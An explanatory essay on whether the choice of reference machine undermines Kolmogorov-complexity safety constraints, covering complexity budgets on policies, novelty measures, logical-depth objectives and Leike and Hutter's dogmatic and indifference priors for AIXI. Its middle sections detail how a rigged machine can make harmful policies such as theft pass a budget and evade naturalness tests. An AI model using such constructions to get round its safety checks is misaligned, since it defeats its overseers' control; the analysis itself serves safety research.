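# Does the choice of reference machine undermine safety constraints based on Kolmogorov complexity?

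## Program length, and what changing the machine does to it

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record itself can print it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s, while working on induction, information and randomness respectively. Their work founded algorithmic information theory.

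Some proposals for safe artificial intelligence use Kolmogorov complexity, for instance to cap the complexity of what a system may do or to give its reasoning a built-in preference for simple hypotheses. All of them depend on the choice of reference machine, because a program's length depends on the machine it runs on. Changing the machine changes an object's complexity by at most an additive constant. That constant matters little for very long objects, but it could matter much more for a safety constraint that depends on a few hundred bits.

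### Machines, programs and priors

Alan Turing's 1936 model of a computer has a head that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing symbols according to a finite list of rules. Different rules make a different machine. A universal machine can imitate any other machine T. It reads a prefix that describes T, then a program written for T, and prints whatever T would have printed. A laptop running Python works roughly this way, with the Python interpreter as the prefix and the script as the program. There are infinitely many universal machines, and the one a theorist chooses for measuring program lengths is called the reference machine, written U.

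Most of the theory also requires programs to be prefix-free, which means that no valid program is the beginning of another. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the set 0, 10, 110, 111 as a small example. The stream 0111010110 can be split into 0, 111, 0, 10 and 110 as the bits arrive, without separators. Short programs are scarce under this requirement, because the sum of 2^(−length) over all the programs in a prefix-free set cannot exceed 1, a rule called Kraft's inequality. Bédard's four strings reach this limit, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.

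The Kolmogorov complexity K_U(x) is the length of the shortest program that makes the machine U print x. For example, the first ten billion digits of π take up 40 billion bits at four bits a digit, and ordinary compression barely helps because the digits look statistically random. But a few lines of code that evaluate a series for π will print them all, so their complexity is tiny.

Conditional complexity, K_U(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when U also has y as an input. Suppose y is a long patternless string and x is y repeated a hundred times. Then K_U(x) is about as large as K_U(y), since a program for x must contain y in some form. But K_U(x|y) is very small, since the program only has to copy y a hundred times.

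Program lengths give probabilities when U's input is a stream of coin tosses. A program of length n comes up with probability 2^(−n), so the probability that U prints x is the sum of these probabilities over every program that prints x. If exactly two programs do so, one of 3 bits and one of 5, the total is 1/8 + 1/32, or 5/32. This is one form of universal prior, a prior being the probability one assigns before seeing any evidence. Hypotheses are usually weighted in a similar way. Each computable hypothesis gets a weight of 2^(−length of its program), so one that takes 30 bits starts with 1/1,024 of the weight of one that takes 20. The programs must be prefix-free. Otherwise, as Bédard shows, a program that ignores the rest of its input could be extended in infinitely many ways, every extension would count again, and the sum would be infinite.

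By the coding theorem, K_U(x) equals minus the base-2 logarithm of the coin-toss probability of x, up to a constant. A change of machine that adds c bits to a hypothesis's shortest program therefore divides its prior weight by about 2^c, so even a modest number of bits reduces the weight by a large factor.

### The invariance theorem

Let V be a second universal machine. The compiler constant c(V,U) is the number of extra bits V needs in order to imitate U, that is, the length of the prefix that turns V into U. The invariance theorem is:

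K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c(V,U), for every x.

To prove this, let p be the shortest program for x on U, which has K_U(x) bits. Putting the c(V,U)-bit prefix that makes V simulate U in front of p gives a program of K_U(x) + c(V,U) bits that prints x on V. The shortest program for x on V is therefore at most that long.

Running the same argument with the machines swapped gives K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c(U,V), so the two measures never differ by more than the larger of the two constants. This bound doesn't depend on x because the prefix is an interpreter, and the same interpreter works for every string. This is why textbooks tend to drop the subscript and write K(x), and why Bédard calls the choice of machine irrelevant for large enough strings.

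The size of the constant depends on the pair of machines, and the way a machine encodes its choice of computer can change it considerably. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, prove the theorem with a machine that selects computer number e by reading e zeros and then a one. Selecting computer number 1,000 takes 1,001 bits. Bédard's machine reads the number in binary, with a marker for its length, and the same selection takes about 20 bits. Bédard also describes a universal machine for which the theorem fails, because it accepts programs only as runs of ones, and a 20-bit program becomes more than a million bits long. The definition of a universal machine above excludes this one, because it requires a prefix followed by the unaltered program.

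In a 1965 passage that Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote, Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could single out one machine without "explicit arbitrariness". He expected "reasonable" choices to give estimates that differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* would hardly depend on the machine. He offered no proof of this conjecture. Even if he was right, a difference of hundreds of bits is negligible for a long novel but may be as large as the whole complexity of a short rule.

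### A million random bits

If the reference machine doesn't have to be "reasonable", there is no limit to how much changing it can alter program length. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* begins its demonstration of this with a natural universal machine, U_nice, and a string s produced by a million coin tosses. With a probability above 99.9 percent, no program shorter than 999,990 bits prints s on U_nice, so the complexity of s on that machine is near 1,000,000 bits.

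Now build an altered machine, U_bad, with two rules:

- On the input 0, print s.
- On an input that begins with 1, drop the 1 and run the rest on U_nice.

U_bad is universal because it can do anything U_nice can do, using a program one bit longer. Every string other than s has a complexity exactly one bit higher on U_bad than on U_nice, while s has complexity 1 on U_bad. Given random coin tosses as input, U_nice prints s with a probability of around 2^(−1,000,000), and U_bad prints it more than half the time.

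The example also shows that a compiler constant can be much larger in one direction than in the other. U_bad needs 1 extra bit to imitate U_nice, so c(U_bad, U_nice) = 1. In the other direction, K(s) is at least 999,990 on U_nice and 1 on U_bad, so by the theorem c(U_nice, U_bad) is at least 999,989. The constant is this large because U_nice can imitate U_bad only if it is given s. Choosing a longer run of coin tosses for s makes the constant as large as one likes, so no single bound holds for all pairs of machines.

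The natural response is that U_bad is a cheat. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, take this line. They call the problem a "philosophical nuisance" that arises only in pathological examples built for the purpose, since whoever built the machine would have had to know s beforehand. Müller agrees that U_bad seems unnatural, but points out that the theory has no obvious way to say so: within it, "all the universal computers are created equal". (Müller's own search for a machine-free measure ended in a proof that the method cannot work.)

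Rathmanner and Hutter's reply is good when someone chooses the machine before seeing the data. It has less force for a safety constraint, whose designers may well choose a machine with particular behaviours in mind. Designers could also build a lot of material into a machine without malice, since a million bits is 125 kilobytes, which is smaller than many ordinary software libraries.

### What survives a change of machine

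Changing the reference machine shifts complexity by at most a constant, so it doesn't affect how complexity grows with the length of a string. On every machine, the complexity of the first n digits of π grows roughly like the logarithm of n at most, because the program only has to contain the number n. For a typical sequence of coin tosses, the complexity of the first n tosses grows in proportion to n. Even a discrepancy of a million bits is only 0.1 percent of the length of a billion-bit string. However, the theorem does not fix how long a string must be before the discrepancy stops mattering. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy and Local Estimations* (2016) stresses this point and notes that the constant can be arbitrarily large.

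Counting results also survive a change of machine, with no constant needed. There are 2^n strings of n bits, and fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so on any machine more than 99.9 percent of n-bit strings have a complexity of at least n − 10. Similarly, Kraft's inequality implies that at most 2^b objects can have a complexity of b bits or less. But these counts don't determine which objects those are. If a string is incompressible on U, its complexity on V may still be less than its length, though by no more than a constant.

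Claims about single objects depend much more on the choice of machine. The complexity of s, for example, can change from a million bits to 1. Rankings can also reverse. A string of a million zeros is far simpler than s on U_nice but more complex than s on U_bad. Moving from U to V can lower the more complex object's complexity by up to c(U,V) bits and raise the simpler one's by up to c(V,U) bits. Their order on U is therefore certain to hold on V only if their complexities on U differ by more than the sum of the two constants.

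The same arithmetic applies to a complexity budget, a rule that admits only objects of at most b bits. An object is certain to be within budget on V if its complexity on U is at most b − c(V,U), and certain to be over budget if its complexity on U is greater than b + c(U,V). Between those limits, it could be either. For the move from U_nice to U_bad, this uncertain range runs from b − 1 to about b + 1,000,000. The change can therefore admit an object that was almost a million bits over budget, but it can exclude only objects that were right at the limit.

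Other choices of machine can undermine a complexity limit in different ways. Suppose V runs only programs that start with 1,000 zeros, strips off the zeros and then behaves exactly like U. V is universal, but every complexity rises by 1,000 bits, so a 500-bit limit excludes every object. Or suppose we choose any 1,024 objects and design V to print each one when given a 0 followed by that object's ten-bit index. If a program starts with a 1 instead, V strips off the 1 and behaves like U. Each chosen object then has a complexity of at most 11 bits, and the complexity of every other object rises by one bit.

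These manipulations look far-fetched for long objects because they require long interpreters, but short interpreters are enough for short objects. *LT^2C^2* (2013), which looks for a usable complexity measure for short sequences, calls the choice of machine "a fundamental problem" for such sequences because the constant can be as large as the complexity being measured.

A further difficulty is that K_U is uncomputable, whichever machine is chosen. Suppose some program could calculate it. Then a second program could go through all strings in order, find the first whose complexity exceeds B bits, and print it. The second program contains the calculator, which has a fixed length, and the number B, which takes about 2 log B bits. For a large enough B, the second program is shorter than B bits, yet it prints a string that no program of B bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction.

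One can approximate K_U(x) from above by running all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and recording the shortest one that has printed x so far. The length of that program eventually reaches K_U(x), but in general there is no way to tell when, because a shorter program may still be running. No comparable method works from below. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff give the proof that any computable lower bound for K stays under some fixed number.

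It is therefore easier to show that an object is within a complexity budget than to show that it is over. Producing a short enough program for the object shows that it is within budget. Showing that an object is over budget is usually impossible once the budget is large, even by mathematical proof. Bédard illustrates this with ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics. If the axioms' own complexity were 5,000 bits, ZFC could not prove that any particular 6,000-bit string has a complexity above 5,000 bits, even though the overwhelming majority do.

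### Why safety researchers turned to program length

Despite these drawbacks, program length could provide a measure of novelty or simplicity that does not start from a list of human concepts. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) argue that if designers could define the set of all bad outcomes, they could program an agent to avoid them, but that this is not possible in a complex environment. Cohen and Hutter therefore pursue a more modest goal, an agent that avoids causing events that have never happened before, whether or not anybody thought to name those events in advance.

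That requires a definition of "new". In a small, simple environment, an agent could restrict itself to actions it has seen a trusted mentor take in exactly the same situation. In a realistic environment, exactly the same situation hardly ever recurs, so almost everything would count as new by that standard, and a useful measure of novelty has to come in degrees.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use program length to measure how novel a moment in an agent's history is. They are concerned that systems trained to maximise a reward can find novel strategies that score well but that nobody intended. They consider a program that scans the history of the agent's actions and observations and halts at one particular moment. The shorter such a program can be, the more novel the moment, because a short criterion is enough to distinguish it from everything that came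 before. Their safety guarantee covers events that a short program can recognise.

Ebtekar and Cohen also use program length in modelling the agent's beliefs. Their agent is a cautious variant of AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward under a universal prior. They regard AIXI as a fair model of advanced systems partly because large neural networks also show a bias towards simplicity, but they note in a footnote that whether AIXI avoids traps depends on its prior.

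*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) defines an event as a set of possible histories. The event's complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs 1 for histories in the set and 0 for all others, "given a fixed compiler". One example is the agent being about to do something that will probably send an email to the White House. Designers don't have to list emails or the White House as things to watch, but the program still has to distinguish these histories from all others. Specifying what an email is could take a great many bits on a bare Turing machine, but very few on a machine with that concept built in. Whether the event is simple enough for a guarantee to cover it therefore depends on which machine the designers choose.

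## A budget on how far a policy may depart from a trusted one

A complexity budget can apply to everything an agent does. A policy is a rule that fixes the agent's next action after any history of actions and observations. Let t be a policy that the designers trust, or a record of how people have behaved. The designers then admit another policy p only if

K_U(p|t) ≤ b.

Here K_U(p|t) is the length of the shortest program for U that computes p's next action from t and the history so far.

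Suppose t describes an experienced clerk who decides which invoices a company pays. "Do what the clerk would do" is a very short program, because t already contains the clerk's judgement. "Do what the clerk would do, but hold every invoice above $10,000 for a day" is slightly longer. A scheme to move the company's money through a chain of invented suppliers would ordinarily need a much longer program. A tight budget therefore seems to rule the scheme out, even if the designers never thought of it.

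Developers already keep agents close to a familiar policy. Cohen and colleagues call this an "appealing and popular proposal" for avoiding the extreme behaviour that reward maximisation can produce, and give the fine-tuning of large language models as an example. In fine-tuning, developers usually measure the departure with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to each action. A budget in bits instead limits how much information must be added to t to specify the new policy, so it can allow a change that affects every decision if the change is easy to describe.

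The budget also limits the number of policies that can pass to at most 2^b, on any prefix-free machine and for any t, because, as Bédard shows, Kraft's inequality still applies when t is an extra input. On a universal machine the limit is 2^b − 1. If 2^b policies had programs of b bits or less, those programs would bring Kraft's sum to its maximum of 1, and the machine couldn't also have the programs it needs to imitate other machines.

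Limiting the number of policies within budget is useful for testing. Suppose that each dangerous policy has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of passing an audit by luck. With b = 20, about a million policies are within budget, so the chance that any dangerous one passes is at most about 0.1 percent. This bound holds on every machine, as long as the designers choose the machine before they see the audit's results. The audit is still necessary, because the limit alone does not rule out that every policy within budget is dangerous.

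### Any list of policies can be the admitted list

A machine with 1,024 chosen objects built in makes those objects cheap. A similar machine can make a chosen list of policies the only ones within budget. Take any list of up to 2^b − 1 computable policies, and build a machine V with these rules:

- Each policy on the list has its own codeword of b bits. On reading that codeword, V follows the policy and makes no use of t.
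- One more codeword, a run of b ones, is a prefix for U. On reading it, V runs the rest of the input on U, with t available as before.
- On any b-bit codeword left over, V runs forever.

The shortest program on V for each policy on the list is b bits long, since V has no shorter programs. For any other policy, V must simulate U, so the shortest program takes b + K_U(p|t) bits, which is at least b + 1. A budget of b bits therefore admits only the policies on the list. V is universal because it can run any program for U after a fixed prefix.

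With b = 3 there are eight codewords. Seven of them, 000 to 110, go to policies, and 111 is the prefix for U. The description lengths on U in the table below are invented for illustration.

| Policy | Bits on U | Shortest program on V | Bits on V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do what the clerk would do | 6 | 111, then U's program | 9 |
| Pay nothing | 9 | 000 | 3 |
| Pay every invoice twice | 20 | 001 | 3 |
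| Send all the money to one particular account | 150 | 010 | 3 |
| Four more policies of any kind | any number | 011, 100, 101, 110 | 3 each |

A budget of 10 bits on U allows the clerk's own policy and "pay nothing", but excludes the double payments and the theft. On V, a budget of 3 bits allows the double payments and the theft but excludes the clerk's policy. The designers could add the clerk's policy to V's list, but the rule doesn't require it.

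One can also build a machine that assigns high complexity to a particular object. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a hypothetical universal machine built to print a row of n zeros much less often than any other n-bit string. On that machine, this very plain string would count as the most complex of its length. Designers could similarly raise the complexity of a policy they wanted to exclude, but by at most the number of bits the machine needs to imitate U.

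V needs only 3 extra bits to imitate U, so someone who checked only how well V runs ordinary programs could easily miss its bias. But to imitate V, U needs a prefix that contains all seven policies, because adding a codeword to that prefix must produce the corresponding policy. The 150-bit policy alone makes c(U,V) at least 147.

Leike and Hutter (2015) find the same asymmetry in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, where they design a machine that makes AIXI stick to a policy chosen by the builder. At one setting, the altered machine needs only seven extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. Their bound on the extra bits the ordinary machine needs to imitate the altered one includes the full complexity of the chosen policy.

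### When a budget carries over to another machine

A budget can survive a change of machine if acceptable and catastrophic policies are far enough apart in complexity. Suppose that on U every acceptable policy costs at most b1 bits and every catastrophic policy costs at least b2. The invariance theorem also holds for conditional complexity, with a constant that depends only on the machines. It does not depend on the object or, as *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* (2012) makes explicit, on the data supplied as input. Two things follow for any other universal machine V:

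- An acceptable policy costs at most b1 + c(V,U) bits on V.
- A catastrophic policy costs at least b2 − c(U,V) bits on V. If it cost less, U could imitate V and run the policy in fewer than b2 bits.

Some threshold on V is therefore certain to separate the two groups whenever b1 + c(V,U) is less than b2 − c(U,V), or in other words whenever

b2 − b1 > c(V,U) + c(U,V).

Kolmogorov expected complexity values on reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, so suppose c(V,U) = 150 and c(U,V) = 200. If b1 = 400 and b2 = 1,000, the gap of 600 bits exceeds the constants' sum of 350, so the condition is met. On V, acceptable policies need at most 550 bits and catastrophic ones at least 800, so any threshold from 550 to 799 separates them. The designers do have to recalculate the threshold for V, because keeping a 500-bit threshold from U might exclude some acceptable policies.

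Now suppose that b2 is only 600. The gap is 200 bits, less than the 350 needed. On V, an acceptable policy might need as many as 550 bits and a catastrophic one as few as 400, so there may be no threshold that works. One could still exist, because the constants are worst cases and a particular V may happen to change both groups' bit counts by similar amounts, but the designers could not infer this from the constants.

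The condition can't be relaxed by much, because a machine can store part of a bad policy's program. Suppose a catastrophic policy has a 600-bit program on U, and an acceptable policy has an unrelated 400-bit program. V stores the first 250 bits of the catastrophic program. If V's input starts with 0, V puts the stored bits in front of the rest and runs the result on U. If the input starts with 1, V just runs the rest on U. The catastrophic policy then takes 351 bits on V and the acceptable one takes 401, so any threshold that admits the acceptable policy also admits the catastrophic one. Simulating V on U takes the 250 stored bits and a little more, so the constants add up to slightly over 250, not far above the 200-bit gap between the policies on U.

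For some tasks, the gap b2 − b1 has to be small because the opposite of a trusted policy is easy to describe. Suppose the agent only answers yes or no, for instance to requests for access to a dangerous laboratory. Let n be the length of a prefix that makes U run the rest of a program and reverse its answer. Putting this prefix in front of the program for "do what t would do" gives a policy that lets in exactly the people t would refuse. Describing this policy takes at most n bits more than describing t. If t is acceptable and its opposite is catastrophic, the gap is therefore at most n.

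Reversing an answer takes a character or two in most programming languages, so n may be only a few dozen bits. The condition then fails for any pair of machines whose constants add up to hundreds of bits. The budget has a problem even on U, because any budget that excludes the reversed policy leaves fewer than n bits for useful changes to t. Cohen and colleagues found that reward-maximising policies can be simple, which suggests that b2 may be low in other settings too.

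Even where the gap is wide, the designers would have trouble showing that it is. Large lower bounds on program length are usually impossible to prove even for a single object, and b2 has to be a lower bound for every catastrophic policy, including ones nobody has thought of.

A natural precaution is to accept V only if the compiler constants between U and V are small in both directions. This would exclude a machine with a long, complicated list built in, because U would need a long program to imitate it. However, Leike and Hutter object that the requirement "just pushes the choice" back to U, the machine that serves as the standard. If a short program on U produces a dangerous policy, a fairly short program will produce it on every machine close to U.

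### Conditioning on a large record of human behaviour

Another possible remedy is to make t enormous. If t holds a large part of everything people have written and done, it will include programming manuals, source code and perhaps an interpreter for U. The choice of machine might then seem to matter little. *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) similarly recommends, for prediction, putting all our prior knowledge on an extra input tape or in front of the data, so that the results depend less on which "reasonable" machine one picks.

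This helps to some extent. V would normally need 800,000 bits to imitate U with a 100-kilobyte interpreter. If the interpreter is somewhere in a trillion-byte record, V needs only its position, which 40 bits are enough to specify. V also needs an instruction, in its own code, to run what it finds, since an interpreter written in Python is no use to a machine that can't yet run Python. Even so, the total might be hundreds or thousands of bits, far fewer than 800,000.

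But the record also shortens the descriptions of policies. A large enough record of human behaviour will contain detailed accounts of frauds, coups and massacres. A program can point to one of these accounts and add an instruction to do the same, which might take a hundred bits or so. To exclude such policies, the budget has to be smaller still, and at that size a disagreement of a few dozen bits between machines is enough to change which policies pass. The budget counts only the short addition to the record, whereas prediction counts the complexity of a whole long string that includes the record. The compiler constant therefore matters much more for the budget, because it matters most for short objects.

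The number of bits needed to point to a passage also depends on the machine. One of the codes that Bédard describes writes the number x in about 2 log x + 1 bits, so smaller numbers take fewer bits. With this code, a machine needs 19 bits to point to a passage that begins at byte 1,000 of a trillion-byte record if it counts from the start, and 79 bits if it counts from the end.

A machine that counts from the end could switch direction first, but if the switching instruction takes 25 bits, pointing to the passage still takes 44 bits. If the budget for pointing is 40 bits, a policy described at byte 1,000 is within budget on the machine that counts from the start and over budget on the one that counts from the end. Neither machine looks rigged, but if the record is in date order, the first gives shorter pointers to the oldest examples of human behaviour and the second to the newest.

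More data makes no difference for a machine built to admit a particular list of policies. The three-bit machine does not use t when it reads one of its seven codewords, so the same seven policies pass whether t is empty or contains the whole internet.

A large record can make a biased machine harder to detect. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest counting a machine as natural if it has a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine, because no short interpreter could contain a complex string.

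That is a sensible test when there is no t. But once t describes a harmful policy in full, the builder can store the policy's address in t, about 40 bits, instead of the policy itself, and make V go straight to that address on the input 0. U can then imitate V with a prefix that contains little more than the address. V would pass any test that allows for ordinary differences between machines, even though the harmful policy would take only one bit to specify on V.

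### Proposals to measure the future against humanity

Some early proposals for an AI's objective have a similar form, with the future of the universe in place of the policy and a description of humanity in place of t. One is *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Its author wanted a formula that an all-powerful optimiser could maximise without ending human history.

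The formula uses the physicist Charles Bennett's measure of logical depth, which is roughly the time a universal computer needs to produce an object from its compressed description. A string of ones is shallow because a tiny program prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because its shortest program just contains the string and prints it. A list of the answers to a long series of hard logic problems would be deep, because calculating them takes a long time.

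The author first proposed to maximise D(u|h)/D(u), where u is a future state of the universe, h is a description of humanity up to now, D(u) is the depth of u, and D(u|h) is its depth given h as an input. In the comments, the author wondered whether the Kolmogorov complexity of the universe relative to humanity, K(u|h), might capture the same idea more simply.

A follow-up post, *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, replaced the ratio with D(u) − D(u|h). This reversed the proposal, which had rewarded a high D(u|h) and now rewarded a low one. The new score is high when knowing about humanity saves much of the computation needed to reach u. The author thought that a future in which human life carried on would be relatively quick to compute from h, whereas h would not speed up the computation if an optimiser had replaced everything human with paperclips.

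Other forum users raised objections. One imagined a world in which people work as the moving parts of a giant computer. The author answered that humanity would contribute little to the depth of such a computation, but the critic saw no reason to expect that world to differ predictably, at the level of physics, from one full of happy people. Using the analogy of a one-time pad, a secret random key that two spies share, the same critic argued that an optimiser could fill the world with patterns that look like noise to anyone without h but contain deep computations for anyone who has it. Another user asked how the formula would rank two futures that are identical except that he stubs his toe in one of them. He argued that if it can't get such a simple comparison right, there is little reason to trust it with the survival of humanity.

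The strongest objection to the revised formula was that an optimiser could apply a scrambling function to h repeatedly and fill the universe with the results. This would score highly because knowing h would save an enormous amount of computation, but nothing human would be left. The author was not convinced, partly because a single scrambling followed by endless copies would have limited depth. The reply was that the optimiser would keep scrambling.

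The scrambled universe is an even clearer problem for a budget on K(u|h). Given h, a program for it needs only the scrambling function and the number of rounds, so the program is very short. A universe that preserves an exact copy of h and never changes also has a short program. A future in which billions of people go on living their lives needs a far longer one, because every chance event that h doesn't determine adds to its length. A budget small enough to be a meaningful constraint would therefore allow the frozen and scrambled universes and exclude every realistic good one. This is true on any machine that isn't specially built to favour the good futures.

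Another commenter thought that the proposal depended almost entirely on h. The author had described h as everything about humanity that might matter, including DNA, brains, culture and technology, in the hope that human values would be included. The commenter argued that designers who could write such a description could tell the optimiser to preserve whatever it describes, and would not need logical depth. The author replied that listing everything that might be relevant is easier than working out what is essential about humanity.

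A commenter worried that the quickest route from h to u would bypass physics and human brains, since both compute very inefficiently. The author acknowledged that depth has "another hidden term in it", the universal machine, and suggested using one that simulates physics, so that no computation could bypass physical law. The choice of machine matters more for depth than for program length, because changing the machine can change running times by much more than an additive constant. A physics simulator is a principled choice and might address the commenter's worry. But physical law can lead from h to a world of paperclips as well as to a good future, so this choice would not by itself make bad outcomes score worse.

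## Universal priors that make an ideal agent misbehave

A complexity budget uses program length to limit what an agent may do, but program length can also shape what an agent believes, as it does for the idealised agent AIXI. Leike and Hutter constructed universal machines that give AIXI poor starting beliefs and on which it never gets the evidence it would need to correct them. One of these machines makes AIXI indifferent between all its actions, and another makes it follow almost any policy that the machine's builder chooses.

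### How AIXI chooses its actions

Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of a general-purpose agent. At each step the agent takes an action, and its environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment is any rule, possibly a random one, that a program can use to produce observations and rewards from the history so far. AIXI starts without knowing which environment it is in. It gives every environment ν a weight w(ν) = 2^(−K_U(ν)) and averages their predictions:

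ξ(percepts | actions) = the sum, over every ν, of w(ν) × ν(percepts | actions).

A percept is an observation together with a reward, and ξ is the universal mixture for the machine U. A policy's value is its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI is the policy with the highest value in ξ. As AIXI acts, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the environments that predicted its percepts well.

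The reference machine affects only the starting weights. Every universal machine gives every environment some positive weight, which is a reason to hope that enough experience will make up for a bad start.

### A machine that makes every policy optimal

Suppose the agent has two possible actions, 0 and 1, and a finite lifetime of m steps, after which rewards no longer count. Leike and Hutter alter U so that every program begins with m extra bits, one for each of the agent's actions in order. The altered machine XORs each action with its bit, flipping the action if the bit is 1 and leaving it unchanged if the bit is 0, and then passes the result to the rest of the program.

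The universal prior treats program bits as coin tosses, so the machine flips each action with probability one half. When m = 3, the eight possible settings of the scrambling bits turn the agent's actions into each of the eight possible action sequences exactly once, whether it plays 101 or 000. So the rest of the program receives the same random mix of actions whatever the agent does. Every policy has the same expected reward and is therefore optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter call the resulting prior the indifference prior.

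Experience doesn't help the agent, because the second scrambling bit is a separate coin toss. After the first reward, the agent may work out whether the machine flipped its first action, but it knows no more about its next choice than it did before. With more than two actions, the same proof works with addition modulo the number of actions in place of flipping.

This machine is fairly easy to recognise because all its programs are longer than m bits, and Leike and Hutter call it unnatural for that reason. The machine must also match the agent's lifetime. If designers extend the lifetime without changing the machine, it doesn't scramble the later actions and the theorem no longer applies.

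### A machine that enforces a chosen policy

The second construction, the dogmatic prior, is harder to dismiss. Pick any computable policy p, however foolish. Let D be an environment that behaves exactly like the universal mixture ξ for as long as the agent does what p would do. The first time the agent does anything else, D starts paying zero reward and never stops, a condition that Leike and Hutter call hell. They then mix D with ξ:

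ξ′ = ½ D + (ε/2) ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. The result is still a universal mixture, because ξ gives weight to every environment and ξ′ contains a share of ξ. (The shares add up to less than 1, which the definition of a universal prior allows.)

Set ε to 1/1,024, so that D has 1,024 times the weight of ξ. Suppose AIXI now uses ξ′ and has followed p so far. Carrying on with p has a value of 0.01 under ξ, while some other action has a value of almost 1. AIXI's comparison looks like this:

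- Following p is worth 0.01 under both D and ξ, so it is worth 0.01 under ξ′.
- The other action is worth nothing under D and almost 1 under ξ. Since ξ has only 1/1,025 of the combined weight, the action is worth slightly less than 0.001 under ξ′.

AIXI therefore sticks to p, although the other action is almost a hundred times better under ξ. In general, it follows p whenever p's value under ξ is above ε, so it may deviate only when that value is close to zero.

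Following p never produces evidence against D. Bayes' rule multiplies the weights of D and ξ by the probability that each gave to the latest percept, and these probabilities are identical as long as the agent follows p. Odds that start at 1,024 to 1 are still 1,024 to 1 after a million steps. A single departure from p that earned any reward would refute D, but the weight on D keeps AIXI from departing.

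AIXI's estimate of its own policy's value still converges to the truth, as it does on every universal machine. Checking the agent's forecasts against what happened to it would not reveal its false belief, because that belief is about actions it never takes.

Leike and Hutter give an example in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly. Let p be a policy that gets only every third bit right. With p as its dogma, AIXI keeps earning an average of 1/3 per bit, although it could earn 1/2 by tossing a coin. Similarly, an agent facing a row of slot machines can get stuck on any machine that pays something.

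More generally, for any computable policy p and any margin, there is a universal mixture under which AIXI's value is within that margin of p's value in every environment. This may require an ε far smaller than 1/1,024, because ε has to be below p's value after every possible history in the steps that matter, including histories in which p has earned nothing so far. With a finite lifetime, this holds for every policy, computable or not, because a finite table can list all its actions.

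In this construction, p can be harmless or harmful behavior. Ebtekar and Cohen deliberately use the prospect of very low reward to make an agent cautious.

### How many bits the bad machines cost

A dogmatic machine is simple to build. It reads ten bits and runs the rest of its input on U. If the ten bits are all zeros, it leaves U's output unchanged. Otherwise, it compares the agent's actions with those of p and, from the first difference onward, replaces every percept with a blank observation and zero reward. Ten zeros come up with probability 1/1,024, so ξ gets 1/1,024 of the weight and D gets the rest.

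The table below gives Leike and Hutter's formulas for upper bounds on the compiler constants for their two machines, with example numbers for the first direction.

| Prior | Extra bits the altered machine needs to imitate U | Example | Extra bits U needs to imitate the altered machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | m | 1,000 bits for a lifetime of 1,000 steps | K(U) + K(m) + a constant |
| Dogmatic | −log2 ε, rounded up | 10 bits for ε = 1/1,024 | K(U) + K(p) + K(ε) + a constant |

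K(U) is the length of the shortest program that makes U imitate itself. All the complexities in the last column are measured on U. The ten-bit figure matches the machine described above, whose weights of ε and 1 − ε come from Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Strictly speaking, the weight of ε/2 in the 2015 proof would need an eleventh bit.

A prefix of only ten bits is enough to stop an ideal agent from ever trying an alternative. Ten more bits make the dogma much stronger. With a 20-bit prefix and ε at about one in a million, AIXI sticks to p even when p's value is as low as two millionths.

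The length of the compiler in the other direction depends mostly on the dogma. If p is "always take action 0", K(p) is tiny, so even a rule that requires short compilers in both directions could allow this dogma.

The thesis adds a case in which the altered machine needs no extra bits. It concerns AIXItl, a computable approximation to AIXI. AIXItl runs a policy only if it can find a proof that the policy never overstates the reward it will earn. The proof must be in a fixed formal system, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

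The altered machine works like U but also searches in the background for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. If it found one, it would output an impossible value, and no policy could pass the test. Assuming that arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, and the machine gives the same output as U on every input. But a proof that a policy passes would also show that the search never succeeds. Peano arithmetic cannot prove this, because by Gödel's theorem it cannot prove its own consistency, so AIXItl never approves any policy.

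This "Gödel prior" is a problem for any attempt to judge machines by program length alone. Every object has exactly the same complexity on the two machines, so any complexity budget allows the same objects on both, but AIXItl may work on one machine and can never work on the other.

### Why the invariance theorem protects prediction but not action

Ten bits would do little harm to a system that only makes predictions. A predictor could give 1/1,024 of its weight to an ordinary universal prior and the rest to the hypothesis that every future bit will be 0. The first 1 in the sequence would refute that hypothesis. The predictor also gives every sequence at least 1/1,024 of the probability that the ordinary prior gives it, so its total loss (minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened) is at most ten bits higher than the ordinary prior's, however long the sequence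 is.

The same argument works for any pair of universal machines. If the sequence follows a computable rule, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the sequence's complexity, and changing the machine changes this bound by only a constant. That constant can still be large, and Young (2026) notes in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that a sufficiently poor machine makes the error bounds arbitrarily large.

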